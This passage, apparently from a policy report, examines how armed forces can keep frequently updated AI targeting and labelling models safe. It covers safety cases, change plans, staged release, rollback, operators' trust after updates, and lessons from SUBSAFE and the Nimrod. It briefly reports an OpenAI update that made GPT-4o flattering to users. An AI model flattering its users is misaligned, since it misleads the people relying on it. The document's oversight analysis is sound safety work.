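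The best-known guide to supporting claims about the model itself is AMLAS, from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides a process and ready-made argument patterns. Its six stages cover the scope of the argument, the safety requirements, the data, the training, checks on the finished model, and its installation in the wider system. Engineers gather the evidence while they build the model. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to a car's emergency brake for pedestrians and reports that it produces 34 documents and other pieces of evidence.

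A programme that retrains its own labeller could reuse some of the 34 AMLAS artefacts and renew the rest. A customer who buys a finished model would struggle to produce many of them, because only the supplier has the training data and records. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that AMLAS covers offline supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples before anyone uses it. AMLAS therefore suits the labeller well, but it suits commercial chatbots poorly and does not cover a drone that keeps learning in flight.

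### Britain's rules on dependable AI

British defence already relies on safety cases, and its rules on AI add duties that apply after every update. These duties are set out in the Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), which the ministry described in a 2025 report as the principal policy framework for the safe and responsible adoption of AI. When developers update a model, they must test its old and new behaviour, partly to check whether it has lost any abilities. Before anyone reuses a retrained model, the risk owner must have enough information about its known errors and weaknesses. Projects must monitor the model's performance and the conditions around it, and must take a system out of use if it behaves outside acceptable limits.

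Several of these rules go further than their American counterparts. JSP 936 covers language models in decision support and personnel work, though it exempts ordinary office tools when the risk is low. The Pentagon's 2024 manual on testing AI left those uses out. Users must help test updates and retrained models, much as Ding recommends. Risk management must also be able to keep pace with the rate of change. Read strictly, that means a project that needs 60 days to assess a model can't accept a new one every 30 days.

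The rules' weakness is that they leave much open. Projects must monitor a system at an "appropriate" rate, but the rules give no figure for how often or for how large a drop in performance should count. A bought-in model must inspire the same confidence as one MOD built itself, but MOD only recommends that contracts consider access to data and algorithms, without which that confidence is hard to obtain. The cover note describes much of the policy as an "aiming point or ideal end state". A second part contains more detailed guidance, but the public can't read it, according to AI Knowledge Tree's *Supporting Resources*.

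UK Defence Journal reported in 2025 that every major organisation in the UK Ministry of Defence had appointed a senior officer responsible for AI. The Defence AI Centre has since published a handbook for practitioners, which, according to the law firm Burges Salmon, treats AI risks as something to manage continuously. The number of updates stopped or delayed under this policy is a better test of it than the number of appointments.

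### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulators face the same problem as armed forces, because a device that improves through retraining would need a new approval each time. In December 2022 Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make, describes how it will retrain the device and test and release each change, and assesses the risks. It can then make those changes without a new application, but a change outside the plan normally needs one. The FDA issued its final guidance for AI devices in December 2024.

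A plan for the labeller might allow the developer to add pictures of 20 named types of vehicle, taken with the same camera and given the same labels. Each new version would have to pass a test on a secret set of pictures. It would fail if accuracy fell by more than one point in any kind of weather, or if more than five in 10,000 civilian vehicles changed from a correct label to "military". The official who accepts the labeller's risk would approve these limits once. The Pentagon's standing computer-security authorisations work similarly.

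The official would also be accepting the chance that a bad version passes the tests. Suppose one new version in ten has a serious fault and the tests miss a fifth of those. Each update then has a 2% chance of bringing a serious fault into service. Over 12 monthly updates the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 0.22

or more than one in five. A plan should therefore state how many updates it covers and when it expires.

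Such plans would suit some military systems, but few weapons. An enemy, unlike a tumour, will change its appearance on purpose to avoid detection, so the most urgent military updates are often ones that nobody listed in advance. A supplier's entirely new model would also fall outside any careful plan, because the customer doesn't know what has changed. The best candidates are narrow models for tasks with a clear right answer, such as a labeller or a program that predicts when an engine needs repair. An official should still approve each version of a model that selects targets or fires weapons, because one missed fault could kill people before anyone invokes the plan's limits.

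### Limits outside the model

The simplest way to manage an unpredictable model is to restrict what it can affect. JSP 936 requires measures that limit a system's behaviour, for example by place, time or function. Bloomfield and colleagues propose a separate safety monitor with three guards, for the environment, the health of the equipment and the system's behaviour. On the labeller, an environmental guard could switch off the labels in weather that the testers never tried, and a health guard could switch them off when the camera is dirty. The length check on the label "tank" is a behaviour guard.

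Engineers can write these guards as ordinary code, test them thoroughly and leave them alone when the model changes. The templates include this kind of monitoring as an option for when changes come too often for the rest of the safety case to stay current. Guards make the system less useful, since a brigade in the snow might have no labels until somebody tests the new version in snow. They also stop only the errors their designers thought of. For example, the length check won't protect a civilian bus, which is as long as a tank.

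A second sensor can also help if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. In an example from Bloomfield and colleagues, two cameras that each miss 15% of vehicles would both miss the same vehicle only about 2% of the time if their errors were independent. Thick fog would blind both cameras, so a camera and a radar would be a better pair. Because conditions like fog can change the result, engineers using the templates should state the conditions behind such a figure and use the worst case if they can.

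### Staged release, triggers and rollback

A rough calculation shows how much a force gains by releasing an update to a few units first. Suppose it has 100 units, each labelling 300 vehicles a day, and the new version dangerously mislabels one vehicle in 2,000. If crews recognise one in five of these errors, they will catch one per 10,000 vehicles on average. By the rule of three, the system must label about 30,000 vehicles for crews to have a 95% chance of noticing the fault. Five trial units would take 20 days to label that many, and the whole force would take one day.

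By then the model has made about 15 dangerous errors in either case, but the trial reduces the number that follow. If it takes ten days for the report to reach the approving officer and for the units to remove the update, a model used by the full force will make another 150 errors in that time, while one used only by the five trial units will make seven or eight. Staged release therefore helps most when a force is slow to roll back updates, and would help much less if it could withdraw a model everywhere within an hour.

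The trial units have to resemble the rest, because a trial with five units in a desert won't show how the model performs in snow. Because units will have different versions for a while, Bloomfield and colleagues also want engineers to check that the versions work safely together. Somebody must also decide beforehand what would stop the release. OpenAI gave its flattering version of GPT-4o to a small number of users first, but they seemed to like it, and the release went ahead. A force can spare the trial units some of the risk by first running the new model beside the old one and recording its labels without showing them to anyone.

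A trigger is a measurement that starts a review or a rollback even if nobody is worried yet. Suppose analysts recheck 200 of the labels each day and normally reject 2%, or four. The unit could withdraw the update on any day with ten or more rejections. Chance alone would produce a false alarm about once every four months. If an update doubled the error rate to 4%, each day would have about a 28% chance of an alarm, so detection would take three or four days on average. A lower trigger would catch the fault sooner but cause more false alarms, and crews who see too many will start to ignore them.

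A daily total, like an average test score, can hide a fault that affects only a rare group. If all the new errors involve ambulances, and one vehicle in 500 is an ambulance, analysts will probably miss them unless they recheck every ambulance.

Rollback is often difficult. The supplier may have retired the old version, other software may have changed to suit the new one, and drones out of radio contact will keep whatever version they have. The old model may also be more dangerous than the new one if the enemy has changed its vehicles since, in which case the commander should restrict the labeller or switch it off. Kessel Run's engineers rehearsed their repairs on a separate copy of the program that scheduled the Kabul flights before changing the live one. A unit could likewise practise and time a rollback with each new version.

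### How the methods compare

There is much less evidence that these methods prevent accidents than that they find hazards. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues credit safety engineering with large reductions in accidents in aerospace and medical devices, but add that regulators and companies in such industries changed a great deal at the same time. Martelaro and colleagues cite safety researchers who question how useful some hazard analysis is, because few studies have looked at what professionals do with it. The times in the table are rough estimates for a system like the vehicle labeller.

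| Method | What it needs | What happens at an update | Time | What it misses | Evidence on accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | Trained analysts; access to supplier, testers and crews | Recheck roles, tasks and information that have changed | Weeks or months at first, then hours or days | How often the model is wrong | Rismani, Dobbe and Moon found hazards in three AI systems but did not count accidents |
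| Failure mode analysis | A list of parts and how each can fail | Rescore every failure of the model | Days at first, then hours plus testing | Accidents in which every part works | Long use in space and nuclear projects; only first impressions for AI |
| Safety case, with AMLAS | The supplier's data and test records | Replace the evidence that describes the old model | Months at first, then days or weeks | Doubts that nobody writes down | Worked examples; the Nimrod had a safety case |
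| Change plan approved in advance | Predictable changes and a fixed test | Release if the new version passes | Months to agree, then days | Changes nobody predicted; faults the tests miss | In use for medical devices, which face no enemy |
| Limits outside the model | Simple rules and independent sensors | Check that the guards can still read the model's output | Weeks to build, then hours | Errors that break no rule | Sound in principle; depends on each guard |
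| Staged release | Varied trial units and a rule for stopping | Wait for results before the next stage | Days or weeks each time | Rare faults; conditions the trial units don't meet | OpenAI's small trial did not stop a bad update |
| Triggers and rollback | Daily checks, version records and a working old model | Set a new baseline and rehearse | Hours each time, plus daily checks | Harm before the alarm; faults in rare cases | OpenAI's rollback took about a day and limited the harm |

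A programme with little time should start with limits outside the model and a rehearsed rollback, because both are easy to renew and neither requires the supplier's proprietary information. STPA is worth doing once, early, to identify anyone missing from the control diagram. A full safety case makes most sense for systems that can kill, but engineers can keep it current only if updates are rare enough for them to replace the evidence.

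The remaining difficulty is time, because ten days of local tests and a 20-day trial would fill the whole month between versions. But the Pentagon's 30-day target concerns what suppliers can deliver, and doesn't require every unit to install each version. A force could install every third version, and others only when they fix a dangerous fault. A crew that needs three weeks to learn a model would then be using one it knows for 69 days out of 90, instead of 27.

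## Can operators catch the errors of a model that keeps changing?

Operators can catch many of a model's errors once they have learned where it tends to fail, but an update can make that knowledge wrong. In one experiment, people performed worse with a model after it was updated to a more accurate version, because they kept trusting it in cases where only the old version had been reliable. Many safety arguments rely on the operator as a safeguard, so they depend on how quickly operators can learn where each new version fails.

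### What the person at the screen needs

To catch a wrong label on a vehicle in drone video, an operator needs time to look, information that doesn't come from the model, the skill to recognise the vehicle unaided, and a correct idea of when the model fails.

How well operators use their checking time depends on whether they know where the model errs. The hurried operator in the hazard analysis sees eight labels a minute and has time to check three. Checking at random will catch three-eighths of the errors on average. If the model errs almost only on tractors, and no more than three tractors appear each minute, an operator who knows this can check every tractor and catch nearly all the errors. If an update then fixes the errors on tractors but causes the model to mislabel ambulances, an operator who keeps checking tractors will catch almost none of the errors and would do better to check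 at random.

The skill operators need to catch errors fades more slowly. *Helping Humans and Computers Fight Together* (Bellotti, 2021) describes interviews in which military intelligence staff said that senior analysts had built their judgement through hours of dull data entry. That is the work managers most want to automate. Bellotti's employer sold AI to the military, so the warning ran somewhat against the company's commercial interest.

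### A more accurate model and a worse team

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) opens with the example of a doctor who uses software to predict which patients will return to hospital. The software is 95% accurate, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and keeps trusting the software's predictions for them.

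To test the idea, researchers paid online workers to play a game with an AI called Marvin. Workers saw 150 objects, one at a time, and Marvin labeled each as defective or not. A worker could accept Marvin's answer, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or press "compute" to get the correct answer and earn nothing. Workers couldn't judge the objects by eye, because the researchers had assigned the defects at random. But Marvin's errors followed a pattern, such as failing on every blue square, and workers could learn it because they saw the result after each choice.

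Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a worker who accepted everything would earn nothing on average. Halfway through, an update raised its accuracy to 85%. For some workers, the updated Marvin made errors only within the old pattern, such as on small blue squares, and these workers did better than they would have without an update. For others, Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously got right. These workers did worse, although their Marvin had also become more accurate, and they had to learn its errors again.

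The payments show how this can happen. Before the update, a worker who knows the pattern accepts 80 of every 100 objects, all correctly labelled, and earns $3.20. In the worst case, the update moves all 15 remaining errors onto objects the worker trusts. The worker accepts the same 80, of which only 65 are now right:

65 × $0.04 − 15 × $0.16 = $0.20

Bansal and colleagues also proposed a measure of how well an update preserves what users have learned. The compatibility score is the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right:

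compatibility = cases both models get right ÷ cases the old model got right

A score of 100% means there are no negative flips. In the earlier example of 10,000 test pictures, the score would be about 98% overall but only 79% in snow, so testers should also calculate it separately for each condition. An update can have a low score without misleading a particular crew if the new errors occur where that crew never trusted the model.

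The researchers then measured compatibility on three real prediction tasks. They trained an old model on 200 examples and a new one on 5,000, and averaged the results over 500 repetitions. In the table, quality is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Task | Type of model | Old quality | New quality | Compatibility |
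|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Simple statistical model | 0.68 | 0.72 | 72% |
| Credit risk | Simple statistical model | 0.72 | 0.77 | 66% |
| Death in hospital | Simple statistical model | 0.68 | 0.77 | 40% |
| Reoffending | Small neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 53% |
| Credit risk | Small neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 63% |
| Death in hospital | Small neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 76% |

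Every new model performed better overall than the one it replaced, but each got wrong at least 24% of the cases that the old model had got right. The old models were trained on only 200 examples. A military supplier would rarely start with so little data, so its updates would probably introduce fewer of these errors.

Developers can raise the score by adding a second penalty during training, which applies only when the new model errs on a case the old one got right. In the researchers' tests, raising the score up to a point reduced accuracy only slightly, but raising it further reduced accuracy more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by fitting the penalty to each user's cases. The average gain was 12.7%, but it varied so much between users that some would hardly notice it. A force that did this for every crew would also have to test a separate version for each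 one. Only whoever trains the model can apply the penalty, so a customer who buys a commercial model has to ask the supplier for it.

### Do people notice that a model has changed?

Later studies support parts of this account, though none of those below repeated Bansal's experiment with soldiers. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) asked people to identify faces in historical photographs with one of two face-recognition models, released four years apart. The software switched between the models without telling participants, who had difficulty noticing the change. In a second study, ten regular users of a site for identifying American Civil War portraits switched between the models themselves and kept diaries for two weeks. They developed conflicting theories about how the models differed. A unit may be worse off if its operators have different theories about a new version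 than if they all know they don't understand it yet.

People tend to assume that an update is an improvement. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, had participants correct a simple game-playing program, which then changed its behaviour. The researchers warned them that the change could make the program worse, yet many still tended to think their corrections had helped. Participants judged the change more accurately when they saw the old and new versions side by side in a situation where the results differed most. The comparison was especially helpful when the program had got worse.

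With enough feedback, people can adapt. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), participants bet on whether an AI's answers were right. After the AI gave a few wrong answers with high confidence, participants bet less and became worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Their judgement began to recover about 25 cases later.

Those participants learned the correct answer after every case. An operator in a war may wait weeks to learn whether a label was right, or may never find out. Suppose a new version makes one dangerous error in every 1,000 vehicles, a crew labels 300 vehicles a day, and the crew later learns what one vehicle in 20 really was. On average, the crew will learn of one such error per 20,000 vehicles, or about one every 67 days. If the supplier replaces the model every 30 days, most versions will leave service before the crew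 has confirmed one of these errors.

Errors are harder to catch in language models because a wrong answer can be as fluent and precise as a right one. Kane and Chaudhry warn that exact coordinates and ranked lists of targets can lead operators to defer to the model. They cite a benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Suppliers have since replaced many of those models, but the wide range means that the trust operators place in one model may not be warranted for the next. *MUSCLE* (2024) notes that users develop ways of coping with a language model's mistakes and may be frustrated when those mistakes change.

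Operators who check only the answers to hard questions can miss errors that an update introduces. Sheng and Lu found that updating a language model breaks not only cases on which the old version was unsure. In one example, the old version correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth and the new version got it wrong. A user who had seen the old model answer such questions easily would have had no reason to check.

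### Automation bias in military tasks

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for it in 9,000 adults from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own forces or the enemy. Some then received advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer, while others received no advice.

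People with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched their answers after its advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% of those with a moderate background and 16% of those with the most. A little knowledge seems to make people overconfident. This could matter after an update, when a crew feels familiar with a system whose weaknesses have changed. However, the survey measured general knowledge of AI, not knowledge of a particular version.

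*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) used the same test to compare 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of the easier trials, and the public in 9.0%. In the trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for how well people had done during practice. This is encouraging evidence for military education, although the cadets took the test three years after the public did and were not under fire.

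The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which looks like strong distrust of AI. This figure is probably misleading. The researchers write that they kept only trials in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer. But the cadets did five easier trials each, with AI advice in four of the nine conditions, which gives

236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524

trials with AI advice in total. The paper counts 516, so it seems to include trials in which the cadet already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change.

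Cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch when the adviser had supposedly "undergone extensive testing and training". Switching more readily is sensible if that description is true, but after an update it may describe the previous version. The experiment may also understate the danger in service. Its advice was wrong about half the time, and a review cited in the study found that people make more of these errors with consistently accurate aids, because they get out of the habit of checking.

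Training and rules can matter as much as the individual operator in catching a system's errors. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a Georgetown University study, compared the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis. Both systems can track, identify and fire on aircraft without human input, while a person watches and can stop them. Army guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement the Patriot's default, and critics said training consisted of rote drills. The Navy had several sailors work on identifying each radar contact, and a 1991 training manual warned them that the identification equipment might be faulty.

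Patriot crews trusted their system too readily in 2003, while the crew of the Vincennes misread correct data in 1988. The comparison shows that an organisation can teach either trust or doubt, but three Patriot incidents and one Aegis accident are too few to show which approach is safer, particularly since ships and land batteries face different threats. In some of the Patriot incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target, so requiring human approval didn't provide an independent check.

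### A thousand targets in a day

Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, tested human checking at high speed. There were about 1,000 targets on the first day, an average of one every 86 seconds. Kane and Chaudhry cite Pentagon data for 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

These figures don't show how long anyone spent on each target, because many people can work at once. The number of checkers matters more, but Kane and Chaudhry don't give it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write that before the war, an Army corps using the Maven system needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell that had required more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If 20 people each worked 12 hours on 1,000 targets, each target would get about 14 minutes of one person's work, compared with 24 hours if 2,000 people did the same. A force that uses AI mainly to reduce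 staff also loses much of the time in which someone might notice a mistake.

According to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. A final decision is a weak safeguard if the person making it can only approve what the screen shows. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval might not be enough to ensure control, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that testing the model alone reveals little about how people use AI under stress, with superiors waiting for an answer.

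### What is known about the Minab school

On the first day of the campaign, a strike hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) reports at least 157 deaths, including 120 schoolchildren. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* reports 175 deaths and says that investigations by the BBC, NPR, CBC and the New York Times found that American forces had most likely carried out the strike. By mid-July the Pentagon had issued no official statement on it.

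AI's part in the strike is much less certain. *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) says American officials confirmed that AI had processed intelligence and helped analysts identify potential targets in the wider operation. That doesn't establish that a model proposed the school or mistook it for a military building. The New York Times reported that a preliminary investigation blamed outdated intelligence. None of these accounts establishes how long anyone checked the target or links the strike to a model update.

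If outdated intelligence was the cause, more time might not have helped. An analyst who checked the target against the same old file would have approved it however long they spent, whether or not a model had put it on the list. To catch the mistake, the analyst would have needed a separate source, such as a recent picture of the building.

Investigators may never be able to establish what role AI played in a strike. When asked about reported AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024 that killed civilians, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had been used, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it*.

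### Helping operators keep up

The easiest remedy is to tell operators what has changed, but a written notice may not be enough. After Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023, it sent the cars new safety warnings as a software update, with a summary that drivers could skip. The Georgetown study cites drivers' videos in which the instructions were easy to ignore. Solomon's experiment suggests showing operators the differences instead. For the vehicle labeller, testers could pick ten pictures that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, and have every operator look at them before logging in. This takes a few minutes, but testers can show only the errors they have found.

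The Georgetown researchers recommend that users requalify when a system changes, as appropriate to the technology. Training all of Maven's roughly 100,000 users for two hours a month would take 200,000 hours, the monthly work of about 1,250 people. A force could limit requalification to operators who nominate or approve targets, and to updates that change many of the model's answers. If the compatibility score is 98% in every condition, a crew probably needs only the ten pictures.

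Planting errors deliberately could give operators the feedback they rarely get in war. Bellotti reports that Google triggered faults in its own internal services because engineers had come to assume the services never failed. A unit could likewise mix wrongly labelled vehicles into an operator's work and reveal each one a minute later. An operator who missed six out of 20 would know to slow down, and the commander would know that the operator needed to. But operators get better only at finding the kinds of error that are planted, so after each update the test team should use new negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. This is safest in a training session. On a live screen, a planted label could lead to a real attack if the software failed to remove it, and NORAD's false alarm of 1979 began with test data on live displays.

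A force can also keep one version of the model for a whole deployment. The crew trains on it at home and then uses it abroad, so they have time to learn its faults. However, known errors stay in place, and the model becomes outdated if the enemy brings in new vehicles. Commanders therefore need an exception for urgent repairs, and each repair should come with training on what it changes.

Slower modes give operators back some time to check the model's output. The labeller could show no more labels each minute than the operator can check, or, during the first week of a new version, require a second source before anyone nominates a target. Either measure would cause operators to miss some targets. A slower mode may be useless to a crew defending against missiles, because a missile will arrive before a second person can look.

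ARI's policy paper *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that brittleness and opacity are design problems rather than operator problems, and that the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a system enters service. The first point is persuasive, since training can't give operators time that the design doesn't allow. The second is too pessimistic for software that changes every month. An update can undermine an operator's understanding of the model, but it can also add a clearer display or a limit on the number of labels.

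### Losses that AI prevented

People would also die if armed forces stopped using AI aids until operators fully understood them. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told senators in May that an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" in the Iran campaign (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*). Iranian fire had brought down two American aircraft by then. Before the tool, staff needed 20 to 30 minutes to turn top-secret threat intelligence into a form that aircrews could receive. With it, the warning reached the cockpit in two or three seconds.

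Conley said data supported the claim but gave no figures, and he was praising his own command's work. The claim is still plausible. A missile crew can move or fire several times in 20 minutes, so an old warning may be nearly useless.

Such a tool also needs less checking than a targeting aid. A pilot warned of a missile battery that isn't there usually loses some fuel and time flying around it, whereas somebody may die if a targeting aid marks a tank that isn't there. Speed is therefore easier to justify for warnings than for attacks, even when the two models are equally accurate.

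The more dangerous error for aircrews is a missing warning. Pilots who have received good warnings for two months may take a screen with no warnings as a sign that the sky is safe. If an update made the tool miss one type of radar, they might fly towards it. The cadet experiment couldn't measure this kind of automation bias because its participants always answered before the AI advised them.

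## What must a safety culture recognise and do when its systems keep changing?

Trust in military equipment usually grows with every year it serves without an accident. If a supplier replaces the model every month, most of that record belongs to models that are no longer in use. The people who command, operate, buy and supply such systems have to recognise six things, each of which calls for a practice:

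- An approval covers one version of a model and one use of it, and it expires. The official should write the version, the use and the end date into the approval.
- A run without accidents proves little. Commanders should ask which safeguards somebody has checked since the last update.
- An odd output is a near miss even when it does no harm. Crews should report it with the version number.
- The supplier is part of the system. The contract should oblige it to report faults and changes quickly, and the military should send crews' reports back.
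- Blaming the crew can hide a fault in the design. Investigators should examine the model, the screen and the training before they judge the operator.
- Somebody in the unit must be able to stop using a model, or restore the old one, without asking permission.

The US Navy has applied several of these ideas to its submarines since 1963. Britain's Nimrod inquiry shows that safety documents are of little use when nobody expects them to reveal problems.

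### What the Navy did after the Thresher

On 10 April 1963 the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. Nobody knows the exact cause. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that the Navy's best guess was that a pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room, salt spray caused short circuits that shut down the reactor, and ice blocked the compressed air that should have brought the submarine up.

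The Thresher had about 3,000 brazed joints that had to withstand full sea pressure. During its last stay in a shipyard, workers tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on condition that the tests didn't delay the ship. They found that 14% were substandard. If the other joints were similar, the total was

0.14 × 3,000 = 420

The shipyard therefore had grounds to suspect hundreds of bad joints before the Thresher went to sea.

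Within two months the Navy had created SUBSAFE, a programme deliberately limited to the parts that keep water out and let a submarine recover from flooding. Other programmes cover fire, weapons and the reactor. SUBSAFE requires "objective quality evidence" for every piece of work it covers, such as a weld record or a pressure test that a named worker has signed. Without that evidence the Navy won't certify the submarine, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done".

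The Navy's re-entry control process requires anyone who opens a certified submarine system to record the planned work and the standard it has to meet, sign for the work, and show that the system is back in its certified condition. Crews and shipyards must also inspect critical parts on a fixed schedule for the submarine to keep operating without restrictions.

Authority is split between three offices. One sets the technical rules, another manages cost and schedule, and the third audits the work, including contractors'. Any of them can halt a certification until the problem is fixed. A manager who is running late can't waive a technical rule, because that power belongs to the engineers. The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board has almost the opposite arrangement, since the under secretary who runs it also receives the monthly reports on speed.

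The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 13 more by the time Sullivan testified in 2003, but it lost one, the USS Scorpion in 1968. The drop is too large to be luck, but better designs and training might explain part of it, so the figures don't show how much SUBSAFE contributed.

Sources disagree about whether SUBSAFE covered the Scorpion. Sullivan said that the submarine was not SUBSAFE certified and that the programme would not have prevented its loss. Kroll and colleagues count it as covered, and write that the Navy had cut safety-critical work from its overhaul to get it back to sea sooner. The Navy should know which submarines it certified, though it also has a reason to protect the programme's record. Both accounts could be largely right if the Navy sent the Scorpion to sea uncertified because it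 was in a hurry.

SUBSAFE also decayed. After two decades without the loss of a certified submarine, reviews in 1985 and 1986 found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success". People had begun to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy discovered this because it had used a new independent audit office and a group of senior reviewers to look for problems. Every year it also plays staff a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing and reminds them that people were dying during it.

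### What carries over from submarines

Nobody can certify a model that a supplier retrains the way inspectors certify a ship, joint by joint. A weld that passed inspection in March is the same weld in May, apart from wear, and repairing a valve doesn't alter a joint elsewhere on the ship. Retraining changes the model that was inspected, and fixing one behaviour can alter others.

SUBSAFE can accommodate changes to submarines as long as the changes are slow enough for engineers to collect new evidence before a submarine sails. The Navy changed the programme's requirements 37 times in its first 11 years, and later adapted it to submarines that steer by computer.

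Its burden of proof carries over well to the model that labels vehicles in drone video. No version would be approved without test evidence for that version. An official might write, "Version 7 may label vehicles on surveillance flights over open country until 1 November." The unit would need a new approval if the commander wanted the labeller to propose targets, if the unit moved into snow, or when the approval expired. The end date matters because the enemy and the landscape change even if the model doesn't.

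Re-entry control also applies to updates, because each one opens a certified system. Somebody should sign a record of which version was installed, which images the testers used and which safeguards they rechecked. Software tools already keep a version history automatically, but Kroll and colleagues point out that the reasons for changes usually survive only in scattered notes, if at all, and a later investigator will need those reasons.

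SUBSAFE's narrow scope may be the most useful thing to copy. The programme can be strict because it covers a limited set of parts. A force could likewise demand signed evidence only for the few functions through which a wrong output can kill, such as nominating a target, and for the switch that turns the labels off. If it demanded the same for every office chatbot, it would soon have thousands of meaningless signatures.

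SUBSAFE's process takes too long for systems that are updated this often. If testing takes longer than the 30 days between versions, crews under a strict rule will never use the newest version, which is tolerable while the old one works. Requiring strict evidence also takes more staff. The Navy hired more than 1,000 engineers after 1998 for a net gain of only 300, and Sullivan told Congress he was still worried about having enough of them to oversee the work. The Pentagon's test office is starting from a worse position, having lost about half its authorised posts between May 2025 and January 2026.

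### "Safe anyway"

The Nimrod had plenty of written safety evidence, but its safety case missed the danger of a fire that later killed 14 people. The safety case took nearly four years to write and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. It was finished in March 2005, 18 months before the fire. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and saved the aircraft.

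The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a form to fill in. Anyone who starts from that assumption will treat missing evidence as a paperwork problem. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* reports the inquiry's wider finding that military safety cases had encouraged "paper safety" at the expense of real safety.

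Monthly updates weaken the "safe anyway" argument but may also make it more tempting, because reviewers who have approved 35 harmless updates will find it hard to take the 36th seriously.

SUBSAFE produces a great deal of paperwork, as the Nimrod's safety process did, but under SUBSAFE a missing record can keep a submarine in port. A force can therefore check its own review of updates by counting how many updates the review has stopped or delayed. If there are none after two years, either the supplier is extraordinarily good or nobody is checking the updates properly. The force can find out which by submitting a deliberately faulty version on a test network, without telling the reviewers, and seeing whether anyone objects.

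Seapower's *Naval Aviation Holds 2nd Annual Safety Summit* reports that Rear Admiral John Meier, who commanded the US Navy's Naval Air Force Atlantic, measured success by whether the controls were in place rather than by the absence of an accident. For the labeller, the commander would ask whether anyone has checked that the new model's labels still trigger the length check on "tank", and whether the old model still loads.

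The inquiry also compared the ministry with NASA, which had lost the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Human Factors 101 lists the causes they shared, including a "torrent of changes", cuts in staff, reliance on contractors and "success-engendered optimism". A military that installs a contractor's new model every month while reducing its test staff has the first three of these. In response to the inquiry, the defence secretary, Bob Ainsworth, told MPs in December 2009 about a new military aviation authority, changes in how the ministry manages airworthiness, and a different relationship with industry (UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009)).

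### Tractors, haystacks and near misses

Suppose the labeller marks a haystack as a tank. The operator notices the mistake, ignores it and carries on. Most people would see nothing to report because the mistake caused no harm.

Accidents are rare, so a force can learn much faster from odd outputs, which are common. Suppose one odd output in 500 leads to a mistaken attack, because the operator is tired or the place looks plausible. By the time of the first mistaken attack, crews will on average have seen about 500 odd outputs. Even if they report only one in ten, the force will have had about 50 warnings.

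US naval aviation squadrons must make their procedure for hazard reports available to all aircrew and maintainers, according to the Semper Admin Portal's *Safety Program*. A report about a machine-learning system also needs the model's version number, the image it processed and the conditions at the time. Few operators will type all that during a mission, so the screen should have a button that saves it. Testers can then run the old model on the same image. If the old model gets it right, the error is a negative flip, and testers should look for similar ones before more units install the update.

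Crews will stop pressing the button to report faults if they see no result. The test team should tell each crew what it found, preferably before the next version arrives, even if it can say only that the fault is known and will not be fixed.

### When the supplier knows first

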